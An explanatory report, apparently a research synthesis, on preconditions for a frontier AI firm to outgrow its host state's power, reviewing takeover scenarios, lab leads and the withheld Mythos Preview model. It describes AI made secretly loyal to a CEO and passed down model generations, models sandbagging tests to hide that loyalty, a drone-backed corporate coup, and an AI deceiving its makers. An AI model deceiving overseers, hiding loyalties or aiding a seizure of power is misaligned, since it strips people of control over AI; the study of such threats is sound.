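# Preconditions for a single AI firm to outgrow the power of its host state

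## What it would mean for a firm to outgrow its state

A firm's host state is the government with legal authority over the territory where the firm has its headquarters, staff and main data centers. That government can make the firm obey its laws. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence think this could change if a firm built AI well ahead of anyone else's, used that AI to build better AI, and ended up with more power than the government.

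A state has several powers that an ordinary company lacks. It controls a territory and decides who and what may enter. Its legislature makes rules that bind everyone there, even without their consent, whereas a company can bind only those who sign a contract with it. The state raises money through taxes, without having to sell anything. Its police enforce its courts' judgments, and its army can back up the police. A company's own assets depend on the same institutions, since its land titles, patents and bank balance have value only because a court will uphold them.

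These powers already reach inside companies that build AI. In the antitrust case over Google's search business, the court appointed the members of a technical committee in January 2026, according to a status report from the Justice Department and its fellow plaintiffs (2026). The trade news site PYMNTS reported that the committee gets access to Google's source code and that the judgment covers products that include generative AI. Governments can also act without a judge. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

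*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, argues that a private company is less likely than a government-led project to end up running the world, because the company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take control of it by force or threaten to. Forethought labels the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

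### Bigger, beyond orders, or stronger in a fight

In popular use, "outgrow" refers to size. Fortune (2026) compared the market values of the largest US companies with national GDPs and found that Nvidia, the chip designer, would rank as the world's fourth-largest economy, ahead of Japan. This comparison is misleading because market value is what investors would pay today for a share in all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. *TOP 100 ECONOMIES* (Martins, 2026) instead compares the yearly revenues of companies and governments. Nvidia ranks 99th there, with revenue of $130 billion on the 2025 company list. Companies fill 67 of the 100 places, but countries hold the first twelve, and the US government collects more than twelve times as much revenue as Walmart, the largest company.

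According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, every company accounts for less than 1 percent of global output and every country for a quarter or less. Writers who see size as a route to power are thinking of growth. Two economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that an economy able to turn its output into more AI and robot labor would grow faster as it got larger, so a leader could pull away.

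In another sense, a firm outgrows its state when it can refuse a lawful order even after the government has used the means it has to enforce it. The test throughout this report is whether a firm can do this. A firm that lobbies against a rule, sues over it or drags out compliance does not meet the test, because it is still inside the system. Neither does a firm that officials could compel but choose not to.

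In the strongest sense, a firm has outgrown its state when it could defeat the state's forces. Such a firm could also refuse the state's orders, but a firm with no weapons might be able to refuse them too, if the state's own agencies would stop working without its product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage goes further, to a lead large enough for complete world domination.

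Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, shows that size alone does not determine whether a firm has outgrown its state. Martins' ranking lists Apple's revenue as $391 billion, more than the governments of Türkiye, Belgium or Switzerland collect. In 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment methods outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged fees of up to 27 percent on the purchases. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and referred it to federal prosecutors, as Scarcella reports in *US judge rules Apple violated order to reform App Store*.

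Apple then let US developers link out of their apps without paying commission while it appealed, according to The News' *Apple vs Epic*. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reported that the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told the judge to reconsider what commission Apple may charge. The Supreme Court will hear the contempt question on January 11, 2027. Apple resisted the order as far as it dared and is still contesting it, but it is doing so in the state's own courts, and it dropped the fees when the judge told it to.

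The US government collects about 22 times as much revenue as Apple. Saudi Aramco, the oil company, is a better case because it takes in more than its host state. Martins lists its revenue at $480 billion a year, against $332 billion for the Saudi government, yet the Saudi state still controls it as majority owner.

A firm would not need to be large to outgrow its state. Armed groups have held territory for years against governments with far larger budgets. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, sketches a future in which police and military come to rely wholly on one company's AI because nothing else can defend against that AI. The company would have power over the government even if its sales never exceeded federal tax receipts.

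A firm outgrows its state only if it becomes openly independent, so a firm whose leaders rule through a friendly government does not count. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* raises that possibility by warning that the most dangerous capabilities could end up with a few company executives or government officials.

### Frontier labs, and what they run on

The companies in question are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best capability anywhere. A model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers feed it text, images and practice problems and adjust the numbers slightly after each attempt to improve its answers. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run, copy or alter the model.

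For that reason most leading labs keep the file to themselves. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from that month, none of which outsiders can download. Customers send requests and get answers, while the weights stay on servers run by the lab or its cloud partners. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, put the best open-weight model 12 points behind the closed leader on its index in late October.

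Compute means the chips, and the time on them, that a lab uses to train and run its models. Each running copy of a model takes up chip capacity, so a lab's compute limits how many copies it can run at once.

An agent is a model connected to tools. Given a goal, it takes a step such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next step, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. An agent can go on for hours with or without a person watching. Because the weights are a file, a lab with spare chips can start a thousand copies of a good agent almost as easily as one. People call this automated labor, and it would make the size of a firm's workforce depend on compute as much as on hiring.

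Three American companies have the leading AI models in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on an index that combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows with a score of 60. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Fable 5.2.

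The ranking of AI firms depends on the measure used. On Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top three places in the last full week of November, Meta tied for third, and Anthropic came next. OpenAI was not in the overall top ten. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which published the table, cautions that these votes measure users' preferences, not absolute ability.

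For now, the host state in question is mostly the United States. China also has strong developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. But according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### The chain of conditions

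For a frontier lab to get beyond the reach of its host state, seven conditions would all have to hold, and each supplies something the next one needs. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21% (0.8^7). They are not independent, however, because a very large jump in AI capability would make several of them easier to meet at once.

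1. One private firm has a lead. Its AI is clearly better than any rival's, and the firm decides who may use it. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Even a short lead could matter, because a lab's best model is also its best automated researcher, and the lab can put it to work on the next model before anyone else has anything as good.

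2. AI speeds up AI research. This would turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind. At an ordinary pace, those three months hold three months' worth of progress. If the leader's AI makes its research ten times faster, they hold two and a half years' worth. The work also happens on the firm's own machines, so the firm need not sell or announce anything while the gap widens.

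3. Officials do not see it in time. A government can only act on what it knows, and Forethought counts the power to monitor among its main advantages. Concealment need not involve a lie. The firm might keep its strongest model for internal use, or officials might have the facts and miss what they imply. Either way the firm gains months in which to gather resources before anyone thinks to limit them.

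4. The firm has enough compute, money and automated labor. Chips run the agents, money pays for chips and electricity until the new technology earns its keep, and the agents do work that would otherwise take many thousands of employees. With all of these in hand, a company could design machines, write the software that controls them, and manage suppliers and building sites on a scale far beyond its payroll.

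5. The firm converts this into physical power. Software alone does not stop a police officer at the door of a data center. The firm would need factories, robots or weapons of its own, or else control of systems that the state cannot do without. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole use of a vast superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military. Power of either kind gives the firm something to hold out with when the government moves against it.

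6. The firm resists seizure. A government that has understood the danger can arrest executives, freeze accounts, cut the electricity, send soldiers into the buildings and take the weights. The firm has to come through this still able to say no, which is the point at which it would have outgrown its host state. It would then have to deal with everyone else.

7. No outside check stops it. Other countries might step in where the host state had failed. Forethought, discussing AI projects that a government leads, notes that foreign powers could threaten war, or withhold components that chipmaking depends on, to force access to the weights, and the same threats could fall on a private firm. Outsiders could act much earlier as well. Cotra proposes that the law should require labs to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Both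 rules would need a third party to verify compliance. An inspector with that job would threaten the concealment in the third condition, and a rival that stole the weights would end the lead in the first.

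## What the published scenarios assume

Writers who describe a company overtaking its government each state some of the seven conditions and assume others. For instance, someone trying to show how a lab could defeat an army has little reason to ask where the lab gets its electricity.

### A short lead that becomes decisive

Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked what would happen if AI rose from roughly human ability to far beyond it while one project was ahead. The outcome depends largely on how long the rise takes compared with the leader's head start. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish the rise alone if it took a week, but several projects would finish more or less together if it took twenty years. A project that finished alone might form a singleton,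 Bostrom's word for a world in which one authority makes the highest-level decisions.

Bostrom used "project" to mean anyone building such AI, including a government, and the AI itself might end up holding the advantage. The concept describes an end point, so it leaves open how a company would first overcome its own country's police and army.

*Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra's 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, starts with defense. AI can now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them quickly enough. Cotra expects that auditors will likewise need AI to catch fraud at machine speed, and that police will eventually need it to stop armed drones. A state that wants to protect people from AI will therefore have to rely on AI, and it matters which company supplies it. For now the state has a choice because, in her view, ChatGPT and Claude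 are fairly interchangeable.

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's, because faster AI research would widen its lead. The government might then buy that company's AI and use it to run its police and military. If the company had trained the AI to obey its CEO, she writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole US government. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

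Cotra proposes two rules to address these dangers. The first, that labs must sell any model they use internally, would stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself. The second would require models to obey the law rather than the company, backed by internal controls that make it hard for a CEO to secretly train them otherwise. This would make it safer for the state to depend on one supplier. Cotra also considered trying to keep several companies level with one another, but she has doubts because a tighter race leaves labs less time to make their AI safe and nobody knows how to keep the companies level.

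The sales rule would be hard to reconcile with other safety policies. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whereas Cotra's rule would open a model that powerful to anyone who could pay. The lab would also keep its chips, so a customer with the same model but a hundredth of the lab's computing capacity could run only a hundredth as many copies.

### Whose orders the AI follows

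In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the old limit on power that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. AI that could do all of their jobs would remove that limit. They consider systems better than the top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and they think a lab could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They identify three ways such AI could help someone seize power.

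- **Singular loyalty.** An AI workforce openly answers to one leader. In one of the authors' examples, a lab builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers refuse because limits would slow the work. The AI will later carry out harmful orders as long as no law forbids them.

- **Secret loyalty.** An AI appears to serve its users while working for someone else. A CEO whose internal models are loyal to him could order them to build the same loyalty into the next generation, and so on until a loyal model ends up in the military. The authors say this would be very difficult today, because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would notice. It would become easier once AI did the research and few people were watching.

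- **Exclusive access.** A handful of people have abilities that nobody else has. This is the only one of the three that does not require the government or the army to have adopted AI, so it is the most useful to a company that the state does not trust.

In one published scenario, the US government puts all advanced AI development into a single program, Project Prometheus, in 2030 and appoints the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems make every future system secretly loyal to him. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks with this loyalty built in, and its tests miss the loyalty because nobody outside the program has equally capable AI. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of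 state.

Reeves works for the government, though he is sometimes mistaken for the head of a private lab. The government gave him his authority and a monopoly on advanced AI, and a company would have to obtain both for itself. The story is therefore better evidence about how a loyalty could spread through successive models than about whether a firm could outgrow its host state.

Forethought's scenario for the private firm is shorter. A company's AI fully automates AI development, replaces the company's own staff, and invents years' worth of technology in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the CEO orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones. The drones neutralise key officials, and the CEO declares himself acting head of state.

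In this scenario, officials see a gigantic industrial company but no army, because none exists until the CEO gives the order. The scenario accepts that anyone building a private army today would need many people and a lot of time, and that the authorities would notice and shut it down. It assumes that robots would remove this obstacle because they work fast and do not become whistleblowers. The scenario therefore depends on how quickly a company could turn software into factories, which Davidson has tried to calculate in arguing that one company could outgrow the world.

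The scenario also depends on a slow government. Officials let the company build a huge robot workforce, then respond with an antitrust case. Nobody cuts the power or sends soldiers to the data centers. The paper points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening, so a firm might not have to beat a whole military. That precedent is weaker for a CEO than for a general. The paper also says that soldiers in established democracies stay loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, and it is hard to see why they would stand aside for a company.

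Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent labs, so that a hidden loyalty in one lab's models would be less dangerous. This would work only as long as several labs had models good enough to buy, and Cotra fears that will stop being true.

### A government that knows and waits

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies in a crisis.

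OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026, this makes its progress on training methods 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. The speedup reaches three times in January 2027, ten times in June and 50 times in September. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress in the story, and extra chips for the rest, so a tenfold speedup in methods makes overall progress about five times faster. Limited chips also slow the work on methods. In March 2027 the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but its progress on methods is only four times faster than without AI.

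OpenBrain keeps a model called Agent-2 for internal use, on the grounds that releasing it would be dangerous. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know what it can do. The company briefs the White House and the Department of Defense because it considers the executive branch the only body able to stop it. They describe Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

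In *AI 2027*, officials raise the idea of nationalising the AI company OpenBrain in February 2027. Tech executives among the President's advisers warn him against ruining a successful business, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's defense contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. The White House then places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, and by August the government is wiretapping employees. In October a whistleblower tells the press that a newer model may be working against its makers. The government then sets up a joint committee to oversee the company, though it drops the idea of replacing the CEO after employees protest.

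The government in this story knows about as much as the company's own leaders and has the means to act. It holds back mainly because it fears losing to China, and a state with a rival close behind it has a reason to help its leading firm grow. The President later uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to have the five trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

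*AI 2027* has two endings, and a private firm doesn't outgrow its state in either. In one, the AI deceives both the company and the government and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, a committee of executives and officials, including the President, controls AI far more capable than any person. OpenBrain buys car factories and converts them to make robots, but the government backs it, and the Pentagon gets priority access to the robots. Some committee members fantasise about taking over with secretly loyal AI. They hesitate partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because researchers have gone back to models whose reasoning people can read, which makes secret loyalty harder to hide. A private takeover becomes easier if labs stop using those models.

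*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) acknowledges that its authors' two earlier scenario endings did not quite show a CEO takeover, but calls a CEO becoming effectively dictator of the world "an all-too-plausible possibility".

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario follows roughly the single most likely course of events and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to a 2026 update on the group's blog, AI Futures. A lab has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the scenario, a similar milestone arrives in March 2027.

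### Why the government might get there first

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, by William MacAskill, assumes that whoever runs the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work) decides whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI improves itself very quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others stop it in time. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from developing similar AI. How far this goes depends on how fast the AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project needs outsiders during that time.

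MacAskill thinks a private company is less likely to get that far than a government or a group of governments. If a company did build AGI first, he expects that its government would intervene and the world would still end up with a government project, set up in haste and without other countries. He thinks the possibility that the first project becomes a world government strengthens the case for having several democracies lead that project, though he does not claim that this would be the best choice overall.

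His case rests on the state's force, its monitoring and its readiness to step in, and the other scenarios challenge all three. In Cotra's post, the police and army no longer work without the company's AI, so the state's greater force counts for less. Davidson and his co-authors doubt that monitoring would work, since a company could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests and, when they wrote, no rule required labs to disclose what their internal models could do. In *AI 2027*, the President has the force and the information but still puts off nationalisation.

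*Soft Nationalization*, an essay about US control of AI labs, gives another reason to doubt that a firm could outgrow the power of its host state. It argues that growing national security concerns will push Washington to take control of frontier AI step by step, and that this has already begun. It rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project because the AI industry has over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. If the forecast is right, no company will get the undisturbed months in which to build a robot workforce. The forecast does less to answer Cotra's worry about dependence, because Washington could take control by signing contracts with a lab, and those contracts could also make agencies dependent on it.

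Forethought's note allows that AGI may not lead to dramatic change, because AI progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors catch up quickly and effects on the physical world come slowly. In that case no firm would have a lasting lead, and the question of resisting a government would not come up.

### The scenarios against the seven conditions

In the table, "stated" means the writers say that a condition holds or that their outcome needs it. "Tacit" means the outcome needs the condition but they do not discuss it. "Left out" means they ignore it, and "denied" means they expect or depict the opposite. The *AI-Enabled Coups* column covers the private company story, and the last column covers what MacAskill says about a company. No scenario describes a firm holding out against a government that is already trying to seize it. The company in the coup story comes closest, but it attacks before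 any soldiers arrive.

| Condition | Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* | *AI 2027* | Forethought, *AGI and World Government* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One private firm has a lead | Stated: a few months | Stated: near monopoly on the best AI | Stated: three to nine months | Stated: one project gets there first |
| 2. AI speeds up AI research | Stated | Stated | Stated: up to 50 times by September 2027 | Stated |
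| 3. Officials do not see it in time | Tacit | Stated: hidden abilities, sudden army | Denied: 50 officials know | Denied: the state can monitor the firm |
| 4. Compute, money and automated labor | Labor stated, the rest tacit | Money and labor stated, compute tacit | Stated: a fifth of the world's AI compute | Tacit |
| 5. Physical power | Stated: new weapons, or a dependent state | Stated: factories and drones | Stated, with government backing | Stated: the project builds an army |
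| 6. The firm resists seizure | Tacit | Stated: the firm strikes first | Denied: the firm accepts a joint committee | Denied: the state takes over |
| 7. No outside check | Left out | Left out | Denied in part: China steals a model | Stated: others must fail to act quickly |

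## Claude Mythos Preview and how long one lab stays ahead

A company cannot outgrow its host state with AI that its rivals also have, so every scenario in which one does gives it a lead over them. The closest real case of a lab withholding a clearly stronger model began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and chose not to put it on general sale.

### Who got Mythos Preview

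Anthropic's best public model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in test scores over Opus 4.6 and said it was withholding the model because of the size of the increase. The main worry was hacking. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anyone else with the model could have looked for the same flaws before the software's makers fixed them.

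Anthropic offered the model only to organizations that build or protect important software, a restriction also reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

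For nine weeks, Anthropic had a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, withholds Agent-2 for the same reason. But Anthropic published the model's test results, let a government institute examine it, and sold access to Google, a direct rival.

The period ended on June 9, when Anthropic released the model's successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale and passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 lifted some of those safeguards for trusted partners, according to the personal wiki mythos.one. Anthropic has kept that arrangement for later versions. Google similarly gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on October 28, 13 days before releasing it to paying customers on November 10, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

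### A rival caught up within weeks

The best outside evidence on Mythos Preview comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and asked models to take it over in 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

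OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Meanwhile, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

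Anthropic was probably still ahead, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much. If the two models were equally good, a gap as wide as six successes to three would turn up about a quarter of the time. The gap was even smaller on AISI's shorter hacking exercises. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

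On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but one competitor had come close within weeks.

It is also unclear how far ahead Mythos Preview was in general ability. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index of test results. An outside attempt to convert the result to Epoch AI's public index put it at about 161, roughly on the existing trend. Todd suspects this estimate is slightly high, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored the same.

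Todd thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are chance, Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. If the lead comes from a larger training run, a rich rival can match it by paying for a similar run.

### Changes at the top

Epoch AI's index combines more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took over in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Epoch puts their median time at the top at about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at 98 days.

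A company can lead for much longer than any one of its models, because a lab often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, and OpenAI's combined lead lasted 194 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI led again for about seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 to that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

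OpenAI's lead in that second period was small. GPT-5 scored 150 on its release in August 2025, three points above xAI's Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points amount to about two and a half months of progress.

Some changes of leader are too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's scores, by 161 to 160. Another edition of those scores puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch's error range for each model is about 158 to 170.

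The index also misses models that labs hold back. Epoch lists Mythos Preview without a score, so Anthropic's private lead that spring does not appear in the index. If a firm kept all its best AI to itself, the index would reflect only its last public release.

Artificial Analysis' separate index shows how quickly a large company can recover. On September 4 it ranked Anthropic first with Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI second with GPT-6 Astra, and Google seventh, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI. Google had been through months of delays and a leadership shakeup at its DeepMind lab, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

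Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the first of a new series of models in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, and general access followed on October 13. On November 10, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*).

Carbon's lead lasted hours at most, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same day. By November 18, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon 61, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Google had gone from seventh place to within four points of the leader in eleven weeks. Anthropic has been at or near the top since September, but two rivals are close behind.

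### Open-weight and Chinese models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw its abilities, so the time open-weight models take to catch up limits how long a few developers can keep any ability to themselves. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in their organization's October 2025 measurement. The average gap in score was eight points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the lag in months is rough.

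Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed models in hacking ability. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it still trailed the leading closed US models at hacking.

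Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, received a score of 153.2 from Epoch, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's score six months earlier. By May, the best American model had reached 161.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave similar figures on November 30. By his account, only a few months usually separate the American labs, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. He had a reason to describe the race as close, since he was explaining why Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks was a real sacrifice, but outside measurements support his figures.

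### How three months could become thirty

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepts that the labs are close together. But she worries that the same lead in months would matter far more once AI sped up AI research, since the gap in ability is roughly the gap in time multiplied by the speed of progress.

Suppose that on January 1 the leader's AI becomes good enough to make the lab's progress ten times faster. A rival three months behind continues at normal speed until April 1, when its own AI reaches the same point and its progress speeds up too. Suppose also that each lab stops progressing once it is sixty months of normal-speed progress beyond the leader's starting point. The table gives each lab's position in the same unit.

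| Date | Leader | Rival | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| February 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| April 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| July 1 | 60 (limit) | 30 | 30 |
| October 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The gap in ability grows tenfold, but the rival always reaches each level three months after the leader, so faster progress gives the leader no more time. The leader would have to do something decisive with its advantage in the months before October.

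AISI's figures help show how big a thirty-month gap would be. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If the rival's model could handle tasks that take a human expert one hour, a leader three months ahead could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and one thirty months ahead could handle tasks of about 83 hours, or two working weeks. This calculation extends the trend far beyond what AISI has measured, and AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast.

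Nobody has shown that any lab is making progress at close to ten times the normal speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the normal speed, a lab makes six months of normal progress in three months. A six-week delay loses three months of normal progress at that speed, and fifteen months at ten times the normal speed.

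### What could close the gap

Leaks and theft are the biggest danger to a leader, because the weights are a file that can be copied. A thief who took a copy on April 1 would get thirty months of progress at once. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so a leader with more chips would keep some of its advantage.

Hiring spreads methods more slowly. Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, which is one plausible reason the leading labs have stayed so close. Hiring would help rivals less if progress sped up. In the example, someone who left the leader on January 1 would know methods that were thirty months out of date by April. If AI did most of the research, fewer employees would know the latest methods.

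A rival can also copy some of a model's ability, though not its weights, by collecting a large number of its answers and training its own model to imitate them. This requires access to the model, so a lab that sells its best model to everyone exposes it to copying, which it could avoid by keeping the model inside the company. Cotra's proposed rule, which would make labs sell any model they use internally, would therefore let rivals both use the leader's AI for their own research and train their models on its answers.

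The leader's rivals may speed up as well. In the table, the rival gains nothing from AI until April, which is probably too pessimistic. Labs sell their models, and a lab can usually buy or build something almost as good as the leader's. If AI made the rival's progress five times faster from January 1, the rival would reach the leader's starting point in 18 days instead of three months. The leader would then be six months of progress ahead instead of thirty. Google already claims some benefit of this kind. Kavukcuoglu said of Gemini 4 Carbon that "our researchers and models are working hand in hand" to advance capabilities faster.

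These checks all weaken if the leader keeps its best model secret. Nobody could buy the model, and few people would be able to leak it. Rivals could still build their own, but they would not know how far behind they were. Foreign governments would have a motive to find out, and perhaps to interfere.

### A lead in tests and the power to coerce

A lead on an index means that a model gets more questions right or finishes more tasks than its rivals. To outgrow its host state, a firm would need a lead that let it keep refusing an order even when the police tried to enforce it. A small lead in hacking might help with that more than a large lead in mathematics would.

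AISI's tests do not show that Mythos Preview could make a firm more powerful than its host state. AISI gave the models access to the simulated network, so they did not have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A government's military networks would presumably be among the hardest targets.

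The flaws the model found were a more serious source of power. A company that knew of thousands of serious unpatched vulnerabilities, with at least some in every major operating system, could break into a great many computers, including government ones. Anthropic gave up this power by helping others fix the flaws. By June, according to the company, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic could no longer use the ones they patched. A firm that wanted power over its government would have kept the flaws secret, but it would have had limited time to use them, because within weeks GPT-5.5 could do much of the same work and might have found many of the same flaws.

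GPT-5.5 also gave the state a choice of supplier, which Cotra fears it will lose. In May 2026, a government that distrusted Anthropic could have turned to OpenAI for a model nearly as good at hacking. The state would become dependent in the way she describes only if one lab kept a lead in defense for long enough to matter. The labs' record so far suggests that a leader can count on a few months at most.

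Anthropic remained subject to its government's power despite its lead. After the June release, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic.

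## METR's review of Anthropic and whether AI is speeding up its own development

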